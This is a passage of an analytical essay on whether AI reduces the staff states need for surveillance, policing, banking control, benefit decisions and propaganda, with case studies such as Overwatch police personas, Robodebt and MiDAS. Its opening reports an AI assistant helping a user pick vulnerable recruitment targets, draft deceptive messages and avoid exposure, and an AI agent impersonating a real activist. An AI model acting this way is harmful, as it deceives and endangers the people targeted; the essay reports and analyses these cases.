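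The user collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels by other means. Claude sorted them and identified people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The user also looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could pressure. Over several days, Claude then drafted messages in the Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and checked the user's messages for mistakes that might give him away. The user offered to pay for reports on the units.

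In this case, AI replaced a translator and a regional specialist, but a person still took part in every conversation. The user also wanted human informants, who can observe things that software reading chat groups from China can't, such as the number of soldiers at a barracks. Anthropic describes attempts to recruit informants but doesn't report that anyone agreed.

A model can also hold such conversations with less supervision. Among its propaganda cases, Anthropic describes an AI agent that copied the writing style of a real Iranian activist and discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI.

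### AI personas for American police

Massive Blue, a company in New York, sells Overwatch to American police forces. The product does an informant's job through invented people, or personas, who exchange messages with suspects online. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* is based on contracts and internal documents obtained through public records requests. The documents list suspected drug and human traffickers among the targets, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

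The personas have life stories. According to Liberty Nation, a news site that draws on reporting by Wired, one is a 25-year-old from Dearborn, Michigan, who has Yemeni parents and speaks a Yemeni dialect of Arabic. Others are a 14-year-old boy, a pimp and someone who recruits outsiders for protests. Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas and round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media. A state grant for preventing human trafficking paid for the contract.

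At $50 an hour, the rate that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, the same money would pay for:

$360,000 ÷ $50 = 7,200 hours, or four years of one officer's work

That is 144 hours for each of the 50 personas. An officer could hardly keep up 50 false identities at all hours for four years, so the product is cheap if the personas have useful conversations. If few suspects reply, or the conversations lead nowhere, the county would have done better with the officer.

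The early results were poor. 404 Media reported in April 2025 that Overwatch had not led to any known arrests as of the previous summer. Criminal Legal News reports that the Pinal County sheriff had made no arrests after six months and was following a lead in an arson case. The publication puts the cost at nearly half a million dollars, well above the $360,000 in the contract. The difference may reflect other spending on the product.

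Six months is a short time for an undercover investigation, and trafficking cases can take much longer. An arrest count could also miss successes. Criminal Legal News asks whether police would treat a persona like a confidential informant and leave it out of the records. If they did, a later arrest might never be credited to the software. But a sheriff who had spent that much on a new tool would have had good reason to announce an arrest it led to.

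Overwatch passes the first of the five questions, because police used it. The contract covered creating and running the personas, but the available accounts don't show how often an officer or a company employee stepped into a conversation. They contain no reports of undercover officers losing their jobs. In principle, at least, the personas let police talk to more people, and the only outcome reported so far is a lead.

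Personas are also less useful for gathering evidence against protesters than against traffickers. A trafficker who arranges a sale with an invented teenager has given the police evidence of a crime, but a student who tells an invented friend when a march begins has not. The police would have to use the student's information for something else, such as planning where to put officers or identifying the organisers. A government that punishes protest would find that information more useful than an Arizona sheriff would.

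An AI persona might also affect protesters without collecting any information. Protesters who know that any new member of a chat group could be software might admit fewer strangers, which would slow their movement's growth. No study has yet measured this effect for AI personas. Protesters could avoid the personas by admitting only people they have met in person, but the police could still send a human informant to the meeting.

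## Automated banking as a means of control

Bankers matter to the argument about AI and state control because they record payments and decide who may open an account, borrow or send money. A state that can read the records may learn which lawyer a dissident hired and who paid for the buses to a demonstration. If it can also control those decisions, it can punish people without sending an officer.

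Whether the state has this power depends on who can give the bank orders, not on whether the bank's work is automated. A government can freeze accounts through clerks with paper lists, and a bank can approve loans by software in a country where officials need a court order to see a single payment. AI adds to state control only by changing what those orders can achieve or how many people have to carry them out.

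### How a bank scores, watches and blocks

Credit scoring predicts whether a borrower will repay:

1. The bank gathers records of past loans, including which borrowers defaulted.
2. Software works out which facts, such as late bills or falling sales, were most common among those who did.
3. It uses these facts to estimate a new applicant's chance of default.
4. The bank lends if the estimate is below a cut-off.

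Suppose that a bank lends $10,000 for a year. It earns $500 after costs if the borrower repays and loses the full $10,000 if she doesn't. With p as her chance of default, the bank breaks even when:

$500 × (1 − p) = $10,000 × p, so p = about 4.8%

The bank refuses anyone whose score is above a set limit. A government could misuse the system by ordering the bank to refuse everyone on a list, whatever their score, which would take a few lines of code and no AI.

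Monitoring payments for crime takes more people:

1. Software checks each payment against patterns that suggest crime, such as a large cash deposit followed by a transfer abroad.
2. A match produces an alert.
3. A junior analyst looks at the customer's history and closes the alert if it seems harmless.
4. An investigator examines the remaining alerts and writes up the suspicious ones.
5. The bank sends these reports to a government agency and may close the account.

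To block an account, somebody first decides that a person should lose access to their money. The bank then searches for that person among its customers, and staff check doubtful matches, since many people share a name. Finally, someone marks the account as blocked, and the bank's computers refuse every payment. Computers have handled refusing payments for decades, so no one has to keep enforcing the block.

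### MYbank: lending without loan officers

MYbank, a Chinese online bank affiliated with the payments company Ant Group, is the clearest case of software doing bankers' work. It advertises a "3-1-0" loan, which takes three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with zero people involved. Fortune (2019) reported that MYbank had lent to nearly 16 million small companies, with a default rate of about 1 percent. It and similar lenders used data from payment systems and social media to assess small firms that Chinese banks had shunned in favour of state-owned companies.

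If a loan officer had spent two hours on each borrower:

16 million × 2 hours = 32 million hours, or about 17,800 staff-years

MYbank never employed the 17,800 people, so it replaced loan officers only in the sense that it didn't need to hire them. Much of its business was also an expansion of bank lending. Many of its loans were probably too small to justify two hours of anyone's time, so without the software those borrowers might have got no bank loan.

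MYbank was still profitable in the first half of 2025, with a net profit of about 2 billion yuan, according to the China Securities Journal (2025). Its assets of 484 billion yuan were more than three times those of the next largest private bank in the newspaper's comparison. But the 1 percent default rate dates from before the pandemic and China's property slump, so it is a poor guide to how well the software chooses borrowers now.

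MYbank still has credit officers. Kapronasia, a consultancy, describes a newer AI assistant that assesses companies from evidence such as patents and video of their premises. Over five months, the share of its recommendations that matched those of human officers rose from 39 to 90 percent. This shows the assistant learned to imitate the officers, perhaps including their mistakes. A better test of the assistant would be whether the companies it recommends repay their loans.

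Automated lending makes it easier for a few people to change the rules for everyone. Suppose a government orders a bank to refuse loans to anyone who has taken a complaint to Beijing. A bank with thousands of loan officers would have to tell all of them, and any of them could leak the order or ignore it for a neighbour. At a bank like MYbank, a handful of engineers could add the rule to the lending program. None of these accounts of MYbank describes such an order, and a lender has a commercial reason to resist one, because it would lose customers who repay.

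### Payment monitoring still needs investigators

Banks have long used software to flag suspicious payments, but they still employ large teams to review the alerts because most are false. These teams were short of staff before AI agents arrived. WorkFusion, which sells automation to banks, surveyed financial firms in 2023 and found that 70 percent had at least occasional trouble keeping up. Help Net Security's *AI is transforming financial crime compliance* (2023) reports that 35 percent would use any spare capacity to review customers more often, while only 7 percent would lay off staff. WorkFusion has a commercial reason to publicise such reassuring answers, but they are consistent with an industry that had more alerts than it could handle.

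AI agents can now collect a customer's records from several systems, analyse them and draft the investigator's report. In October 2026 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that this could cut the human effort in investigations by 30 to 50 percent. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, McKinsey said it had seen banks reduce processing time by more than 40 percent. People still make the decisions, and 30 to 50 percent of the agents may be needed just to check and document the work. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so its figures need independent confirmation.

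With a saving of 40 percent, a bank could either do without 400 of every 1,000 investigators or investigate two-thirds more alerts.

Bank executives increasingly talk about cutting jobs. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that in May 2026 HSBC was considering about 20,000 cuts because it expected AI to shrink its middle and back offices. Standard Chartered planned to eliminate more than 15 percent of its corporate function roles by 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Could Help Eliminate 200K EU Banking Jobs By 2030* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that 35 European banks would lose a tenth of their 2.1 million jobs, including some in compliance.

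These plans and forecasts cover whole banks, and Morgan Stanley's also includes the effect of branch closures. None gives the number of investigators who have left because an AI agent took over their work. Jason Napier, head of European bank research at UBS, said at the end of 2025 that banks weren't yet becoming more efficient. By June 2026 banks were trying AI in transaction monitoring and customer service, but The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* quotes a former head of Barclays who expects banks to keep using separate tools for single tasks for some years.

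Regulators give banks a reason to keep human staff. An expert at the European Banking Authority told The Business Times that the technology to fully automate customer identity checks already exists, but that banks should keep some human oversight. The US manual for bank examiners mentions adequate staffing. Moody's *AI augmentation for compliance investigators* says that banks often tell regulators they don't intend to use AI to reduce headcount. The law firm Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) cites a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America as a warning against relying too much on automated monitoring.

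Cheaper investigations could even help some customers keep their accounts. Suppose that a customer earns the bank $60 a year and sets off two false alerts, each of which takes 40 minutes to clear at $50 an hour:

2 × 40 minutes × $50 an hour = about $67

The bank loses $7 a year on this customer and might close her account, although she has done nothing wrong. If AI agents cut the investigators' time by 40 percent, clearing her alerts costs $40 and she becomes profitable again, as long as the software costs less than $20.

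The state could gain more from AI than the banks do. FinCEN, the US financial crime bureau, receives about 4 million reports a year and leaves most of them unread. Reading them all, at ten minutes each, would take 370 full-time officials. A language model could summarise them all and link those that mention the same person, so the government would learn far more without collecting any new data.

### China's social credit system

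China's social credit system consists of many separate lists and databases that courts, ministries and city governments keep for their own purposes. Much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations. The system has inspired a common picture of automated control, in which software calculates a single score for every citizen from purchases, friendships and camera footage, and a low score shuts people out of ordinary life, but China has no such national score.

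The best-known list of individuals names people who have not complied with a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. If a court finds that a debtor can pay but will not, it adds his name and identity number to the list. Airlines and railways then refuse to sell him plane or high-speed train tickets, which only requires their ticketing systems to look up his number.

Some cities have tried scoring residents on good and bad behaviour. These schemes relied heavily on local officials to report behaviour and enter the points, and a score in one city usually had no effect in another. Many foreign accounts confused the government's lists with Sesame Credit, a commercial score from Ant Group.

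Language models could help officials fill such lists, for example by reading complaints and picking out names. But to give everyone a single score, the agencies would also have to share their records and agree on how many points an unpaid fine is worth compared with a petition to Beijing.

### Canada's frozen accounts

In February 2022, protesters against COVID rules blocked central Ottawa with lorries, and others blocked border crossings. The Canadian government declared a public order emergency and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in the blockades, without a court order. Police gave the banks names, and bank staff found and froze a few hundred accounts. The government ended the emergency nine days after declaring it, and the banks released most of the accounts soon afterwards. In 2024 a federal court ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable.

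AI would have added little to the freezing of accounts, since the staff of several large banks can handle a few hundred names. But it could have searched payment records for donations to the protest, hotel bookings in central Ottawa or repeated fuel purchases near a blockade, and suggested thousands more people. Many of them would have been tourists or residents who were only buying fuel.

The government didn't need AI to freeze more supporters' accounts, though. A leaked list of donors was already circulating, and the police said they had not given the banks any such list. A decision about whom to punish therefore limited the number of frozen accounts more than a shortage of clerks did. AI would have mattered more to a government that wanted to punish every sympathiser and didn't mind freezing bystanders' accounts.

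### Red health codes in Henan

In April 2022, several rural banks in China's Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that the health codes on their phones had turned red. A red code was supposed to mark a COVID risk, and it kept people off public transport and out of most public buildings. The city's discipline inspectors later found that officials had ordered red codes for more than a thousand depositors, and they punished five officials.

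The scheme required a list of depositors, access to the health code system and someone to match the two, but no AI. If the authorities had assigned each of 1,000 depositors a team of five, as Pei describes, they would have needed 5,000 watchers. Instead, a few officials did most of that work from their desks.

The officials still relied on the guards and drivers who checked everyone's code. But a guard saw only a red screen, which didn't show that its owner was a saver trying to get her money back. He might have let her through if he had known. By disguising the reason for the order, the officials made the guards much less likely to refuse it, without replacing any of them.

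The red codes failed to end the protests. A large crowd of depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou that July, and security men, many in plain clothes, broke up the demonstration by force. The officials had also exposed themselves by marking so many people at once, because depositors talked to each other and quickly saw what they had in common. AI might have helped the officials be more selective. Software that read chat groups and train bookings could have picked out the fifty people most likely to organise a protest, and fifty red codes would have been much easier to explain as a mistake.

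### What state digital currencies make possible

A state digital currency is electronic money that a country's central bank issues, whereas money in an ordinary account is a debt that a commercial bank owes its customer. Such a currency could put the record of payments and the power to block them in one place.

Russia has gone furthest in this direction. It began rolling out the digital ruble on 1 September 2026. Opening an account is optional, and each person can have only one, on the central bank's own platform (Inc. Russia, 2026). People can move up to 300,000 rubles a month into it, nearly $3,500 according to *Russia begins rollout of digital ruble* (Abay and Yildirim, 2026). Meduza's *Russia’s ‘digital ruble’ goes live on September 1. Here’s what we know* reports that both the central bank and Rosfinmonitoring, the anti-money-laundering agency, can see the transactions.

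Meduza adds that the central bank could already trace most payments easily. The larger change is that the state no longer has to go through commercial banks, where an employee could delay a request or warn a customer. The state therefore needs fewer people to cooperate. This results from the design of the payment system and does not depend on AI.

Digital money can also carry conditions, as in Meduza's theoretical example of a child benefit that parents can use only for certain purposes. An ordinary program could enforce this by checking the type of shop requesting payment. The authorities would need AI only for vaguer rules, such as a ban on paying for anything that helps the opposition, and the AI would probably block many harmless purchases.

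China's digital yuan is much older and looks enormous. By the end of September 2026 people and organisations had used it for 4.3 billion transactions worth about 31 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). But in September itself there were only 99.67 million transactions, worth 1.87 trillion yuan. The Paypers' *China introduces interest on digital BNY to boost adoption* puts the number of wallets at the end of 2025 at 230 million for individuals and 19 million for businesses:

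99.67 million ÷ 249 million = 0.4 transactions per wallet in a month

1.87 trillion ÷ 99.67 million = about 18,800 yuan per transaction

The average digital yuan wallet was used about twice in five months, and the average payment was roughly $2,800, far larger than a grocery bill. This fits *What to watch as China prepares its digital yuan for prime time* (Chhangani, 2026), which finds that the currency is used mainly in public-sector payments and controlled commercial settings. WeChat Pay and Alipay together have about 80 percent of the mobile payment market, so the state would learn far more about how people spend from their records than from digital yuan transactions.

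That could change if officials push people to use the digital yuan. CVJ.CH's *China treibt digitalen Yuan (e-CNY) auf breiter Front voran* reports that local authorities have set numerical adoption targets. They are also testing smart contracts, programs that release money when certain conditions are met, for government spending and salaries. The lowest tier of wallet remains anonymous.

The digital euro doesn't exist yet. In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) expected a pilot in 2027, and the EU had pledged to agree on the law by the end of 2026, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026). In a letter to a member of the European Parliament, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote that only a user's payment provider could link online payments to the user's identity, and that only the payer and the payee would know the details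 of offline payments.

A parliamentary committee wants to bar the ECB from seeing any personal identification data and to cap how many digital euros people can hold, according to the European Parliament's *Establishment of the digital euro* (2026). PPC Land reports that the European Commission's original proposal also rules out money that people can spend only on particular goods.

In a piece published by TU Dresden (2026), an expert criticises these privacy protections for covering the ECB but not the private companies that would manage accounts. He also doubts that offline payments will stay anonymous. If he is right about the companies, the authorities could demand a person's records from the payment provider, which would give them about the same access to online digital euros as to an ordinary bank account.

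In the United States, by contrast, a provision in a housing bill bars the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency until the end of 2030 and requires explicit permission from Congress after that (The Paypers, *US Senate passes housing bill with CBDC Ban to 2030*). The provision was due to become law on 11 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *US CBDC Ban Set to Become Law at Midnight*, 2026). The ban prevents the central bank from building a platform like Russia's, but American authorities can still obtain records from commercial banks and order them to freeze accounts.

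## Tax and benefit offices that removed human checks

An administrative decision applies a general rule to one person or family, such as awarding a student a grant, fining a driver or making a family pay back a benefit. Large tax and benefit offices make millions of these decisions a year, and software was making many of them long before language models existed.

An official can contribute to a decision in three ways. She checks facts, for example by asking an employer when somebody worked. Where a rule leaves her discretion, she makes a judgment, for example about whether a student's parents are unwilling to pay for his studies. She hears objections from people who think the office has made a mistake.

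### How Dutch grant officers disappeared

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced what happened to officials' discretion when computers took over Dutch student grants. Officials in the old grants department knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. But the officials could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car might decide he could pay for his own education.

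Offices began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the rules became more detailed and left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Under a 1986 law, clerks typed in students' forms and the computer made the decision alone. Later, students began entering their own data, and the clerks' jobs started to disappear too. An official looked at a case only if the student objected.

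Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computers sent a fixed fine. The new law did not allow a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the systems, who decide what vague terms mean and which records to combine. A court later rejected the way designers of the student finance system had coded the rules on travel expenses. A designer who misreads a rule can harm everyone it covers, not only the people whose cases a single official handles.

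The grants office is a clear case of replacement without AI, since hundreds of case managers lost their role. The replacement depended on many similar cases and a law that could be written as "if this, then that". Laws that tell officials to weigh several interests were much harder to automate. Language models could make this easier because they can give an answer even when a rule is vague, though the answer may be wrong.

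### Robodebt: spreading a year's pay over 26 fortnights

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded money from current and former welfare recipients based on a simple calculation. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that investigated the scheme.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt divided each total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

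Suppose that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she has no income. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, the system calculates:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

(A$1,000 − A$400) × 50% = A$300 overpaid a fortnight

A$300 × 13 = A$3,900

She owes nothing but receives a demand for A$3,900, possibly with a 10 percent penalty. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that in 2014 about 53 percent of casual workers in Australia had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

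The Department of Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but only to choose files for review. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, concentrating on those with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to supply details of what they had paid.

In 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 differences from three financial years:

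866,857 ÷ 20,000 = about 43 years of manual reviews

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt itself. To achieve that, the department had to keep its staff out of most cases. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. If they didn't respond, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. It could do the same to people who confirmed that their annual income total was right, without warning them that this could happen.

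In September 2016 the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week, about as many as the reviews officials used to finish in a year. The number of debts is a better measure of the increase, because a notification only opened a case. By 27 January 2017, about half a year after the online system's first release, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, five times as many as the department used to review in a year.

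Much of the checking had moved to the recipients. They had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. If 381,000 people, the number who later received refunds, had spent five hours each on this, it would have come to:

381,000 × 5 hours = 1.9 million hours, or about 1,060 staff-years

The online system worked so badly that the department still had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

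### How Robodebt ended

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The submission to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new legislation was needed. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six people referred to the commission over Robodebt had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was a senior official who intentionally misled the department while preparing the Cabinet submission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

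By early 2017 newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, including one about a young man's suicide. Ministers defended the scheme. Members of an administrative tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove the money was owed, but the department corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on the advice.

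Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In November, more than three years after the full launch, the government stopped raising debts solely on that basis. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, almost A$2,000 each on average, and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion.

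The Royal Commission estimated the net cost of the robodebt scheme at A$565 million, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share this compensation and puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which probably includes cancelled debts.

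### What Robodebt means for an argument about AI

The evidence on four of the five questions about any system is clearer for Robodebt than for the surveillance cases. The government used it, it raised debts without a person involved, it reached far more people than before, and people paid hundreds of millions of dollars as a result. But AI wasn't the cause, because an ordinary spreadsheet could do the calculation.

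This weakens the claim that AI is what frees a government from needing staff. The shortage of officials had limited how many careful reviews the government could do, and it got around that limit by giving up careful reviews. A government willing to accept that many mistakes could have done the same decades ago.

A better model couldn't have saved the scheme by studying the same data, because an annual total doesn't show when somebody earned the money. AI could instead have helped with the checks that Robodebt dropped, such as reading payslips and writing to employers. Suppose that a proper check takes an official two hours, but only ten minutes if software gathers and summarises the evidence:

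866,857 × 2 hours = about 963 staff-years

866,857 × 10 minutes = about 80 staff-years

A government that has to justify its decisions in court needs evidence about each person. So AI matters more to it than to a government that can make do with crude rules like those of the IJOP database in Xinjiang.

The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element from Robodebt "was a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This is convincing for the individual debts, because an official who rang the employer would have found many of the mistakes. But people were involved at every stage of designing and defending the scheme, and some knew about the legal problem.

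### Michigan: fewer errors with people, but still far too many

Michigan's unemployment agency let its MiDAS system decide fraud cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965.

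The agency also went back over about 28,000 fraud findings in which people had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results for the first half of them:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93 percent |
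| Software with some human involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5 percent |

The 93 percent error rate in the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covers only the cases that the state had reviewed by then. Even if every other finding was correct, the system was wrong in 39 percent of all 53,633 cases, so its true error rate was between 39 percent and almost 100 percent.

Cases with human involvement had about half as many errors. Some of the difference may come from the cases themselves, because nobody randomly assigned them to people or software. Even with human involvement, the fraud office was wrong nearly half the time, which is still a very bad record.

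Most of the errors in the second group had the same cause as those in Australia. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so the person seemed to have worked in weeks when they had not. A human who checked the calculation without asking the employer about individual weeks would have made the same mistake as the software.

After August 2015, only trained staff could make unemployment fraud findings in Michigan. By August 2017, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

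### The Netherlands: officials who wouldn't explain

The system in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was closer to AI. The tax authority used a model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, then flagged new ones that looked suspicious. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the model used a few dozen indicators, including whether an applicant had a second nationality.

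BTW Media points out that selection by the model was not a final decision. The tax authority asked parents for more proof that they were entitled to the money. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when parents asked what was wrong or missing, officials often gave no answer. Without one, a parent who had forgotten a signature, for example, would have struggled to correct the mistake.

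The authority stopped the benefits of thousands of families and demanded back what it had paid. NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations* reports that a committee found at least 3,532 children were taken from their families after the scandal caused financial turmoil at home.

According to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry blamed more than the software. It found that the finance ministry ran the benefits as a "mass process" and rarely considered individual circumstances, and that judges had failed to protect people. Officials kept their jobs in this case, but they gave people little of the individual consideration that makes a human official useful to them.

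There is no reliable error rate. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate that 26,000 recipients were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. The government eventually compensated 44,000 parents, but insiders quoted in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) said at least 20,000 of them were not really victims.

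Many of the disputed cases depend on whether the tax authority sent a letter before it stopped a family's benefits. The government assumed that its records of these letters were incomplete and believed parents who said they had received none. Government auditors later confirmed the records. The ministry says it can't tell how many payments were wrong without rechecking every file. Even a full recheck would not give the model's error rate, because a family could have received its letter and still be innocent of fraud.

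### A million hours at an American agency

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, aims to save or automate one million hours of work, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* says this is an annual figure and that GSA had already cut nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024.

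A million hours sounds like enough to run an agency, but at 1,800 hours a year it is the work of about 556 people. At least 2,100 GSA employees had already accepted the government's deferred resignation offer by July 2025, as Government Executive (2025) reported:

2,100 × 1,800 hours = 3.78 million hours a year

Even if GSA reached its goal, that would make up for only about a quarter of their working time, and GSA also lost other staff through layoffs.

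AI accounts for less than half of the hours the agency says it has saved so far. FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* gives a total of about 900,000 hours, of which about 400,000 came from using AI and the rest from employees who pointed out processes the agency could improve. If the 400,000 hours are an annual saving, they equal the work of 222 people, about a tenth of those who took the offer.

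The staff cuts also came before the automation. SamSearch's *GSA Initiates AI Automation Program to Address Workforce Shortages* describes the automation as a response to the cuts, and GSA's acting head said in July 2025 that the tools were "not about eliminating workers". So AI probably didn't cause most of the departures. It could still replace staff if it lets the agency leave their posts empty, but judging by the numbers, most of the departed employees' work probably went elsewhere or stopped.

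The number of hours saved doesn't show what happened to the work of staff who left. An auditor would need to list their tasks, then find out who does each one now and whether it takes longer. Some of the work may have ended. For example, GSA closed 18F, its technology consultancy for other agencies, and no count of automated hours would include the projects that 18F would have started.

The General Services Administration (GSA) shows how quickly office staff can adopt AI tools. FedManager reports that 70 percent of GSA's workforce regularly uses AI, up from 15 percent at the start of the Trump administration. In June 2026 the agency published a guide to help other agencies automate, according to Nextgov's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). But GSA mostly handles purchasing and looks after buildings, so its savings are weak evidence of how well AI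 would judge a benefit claim. Immigration enforcement, which does make decisions about individuals, was planning to hire more analysts.

### The case for automatic decisions

Defenders of automation say that software treats people more quickly and equally than officials do. The best evidence for this is research from comparable agencies, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when they were fully supported by expert systems, programs that apply legal rules written as code. This is easy to believe given their account of the old grants department, where officials looked out of the window to see who came by car.

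That research dates from 2000 and concerns software that follows explicit rules. It doesn't show that a language model would apply a vague rule equally well. It also measures whether decisions follow the law, so it can't settle whether a rule such as the fixed speeding fine is fair to a driver who never saw a sign.

Automation can also help people get benefits they would otherwise miss. Estonia often pays benefits such as parental support without waiting for an application, according to Savage Minds. This spares new parents the forms and reaches those who didn't know they could claim. Errors also do less harm when software pays people than when it demands money from them. If Estonia pays a family by mistake, the state bears the loss at first, whereas an Australian with a false debt had to disprove it or pay.

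Applying the same rule to everyone spreads a mistake widely, but it can make the mistake easier to undo. Once the Australian government admitted that income averaging was wrong, it could identify the debts based on it and refund them. Nobody could have identified and compensated every Dutch girl who got a smaller grant because an official thought she could sew.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) calls for a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, a plain explanation of how the system works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggests a body with the power to audit such systems, but it doesn't recommend banning them. An expert could have spotted Robodebt's income averaging in an afternoon by reading its rules. A language model that judges a whole file has no such rules to read, so an auditor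 would have to test it on many cases that careful officials had already decided.

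## AI in the production of propaganda and in censorship

Propaganda needs an audience to do harm, whereas a false debt harms someone as soon as a benefit office sends the letter. Claims about AI propaganda often confuse three quantities: how much text propagandists produce, how many people see it, and how many change their minds. Persuasion experiments measure the third. Language models clearly make text cheaper to produce, but an operation can publish ten times as much without gaining any readers. Censors reduce the number of people who see what others have written.

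### Who wrote propaganda before language models

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. In many of them, local commentators sent in social media posts they had written while posing as ordinary citizens, as proof that they had done their assignments. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) uses the archive to identify similar posts across China, and estimates that the government fabricates about 448 million a year. A 2016 draft of the paper estimated 488 million.

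People call these commentators the "50-cent party", after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) per post. King and colleagues found no evidence of such payments. Of the 43,797 posts in the emails, 99.3 percent came from more than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. Each agency averaged about ten posts a month. King and colleagues guess that the work is part of an official's job, or at least counts in performance reviews.

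If each of the 448 million posts took three minutes to write:

448 million × 3 minutes = 22.4 million hours, or about 12,400 staff-years

This is a small staff for a country of 1.4 billion people. A language model could save most of the writing time, but the government could dismiss hardly anyone, because a tax official who writes a few posts a month is still needed to collect taxes.

Most of the posts praise China or celebrate the Communist Party's revolutionary history, and few argue with anyone. King and colleagues infer that the government uses them to distract the public from grievances and possible protests. Text that takes little effort to produce suits this purpose well, because a post can change the subject without convincing anyone.

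Russia's Internet Research Agency employed full-time propagandists. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts its staff at 400. Around the 2016 US election, Russian operations published almost 1,000 items a week at their height, through 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is two or three items per staff member per week, so many of the staff probably worked on other countries or did work other than writing. The items reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, though this can mean only that an item appeared in a user's feed. Researchers still disagree about what effect the items had.

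### DC Weekly before and after its language model

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of what happens when a real propaganda operation adopts a language model. They studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation, an organised attempt to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it.

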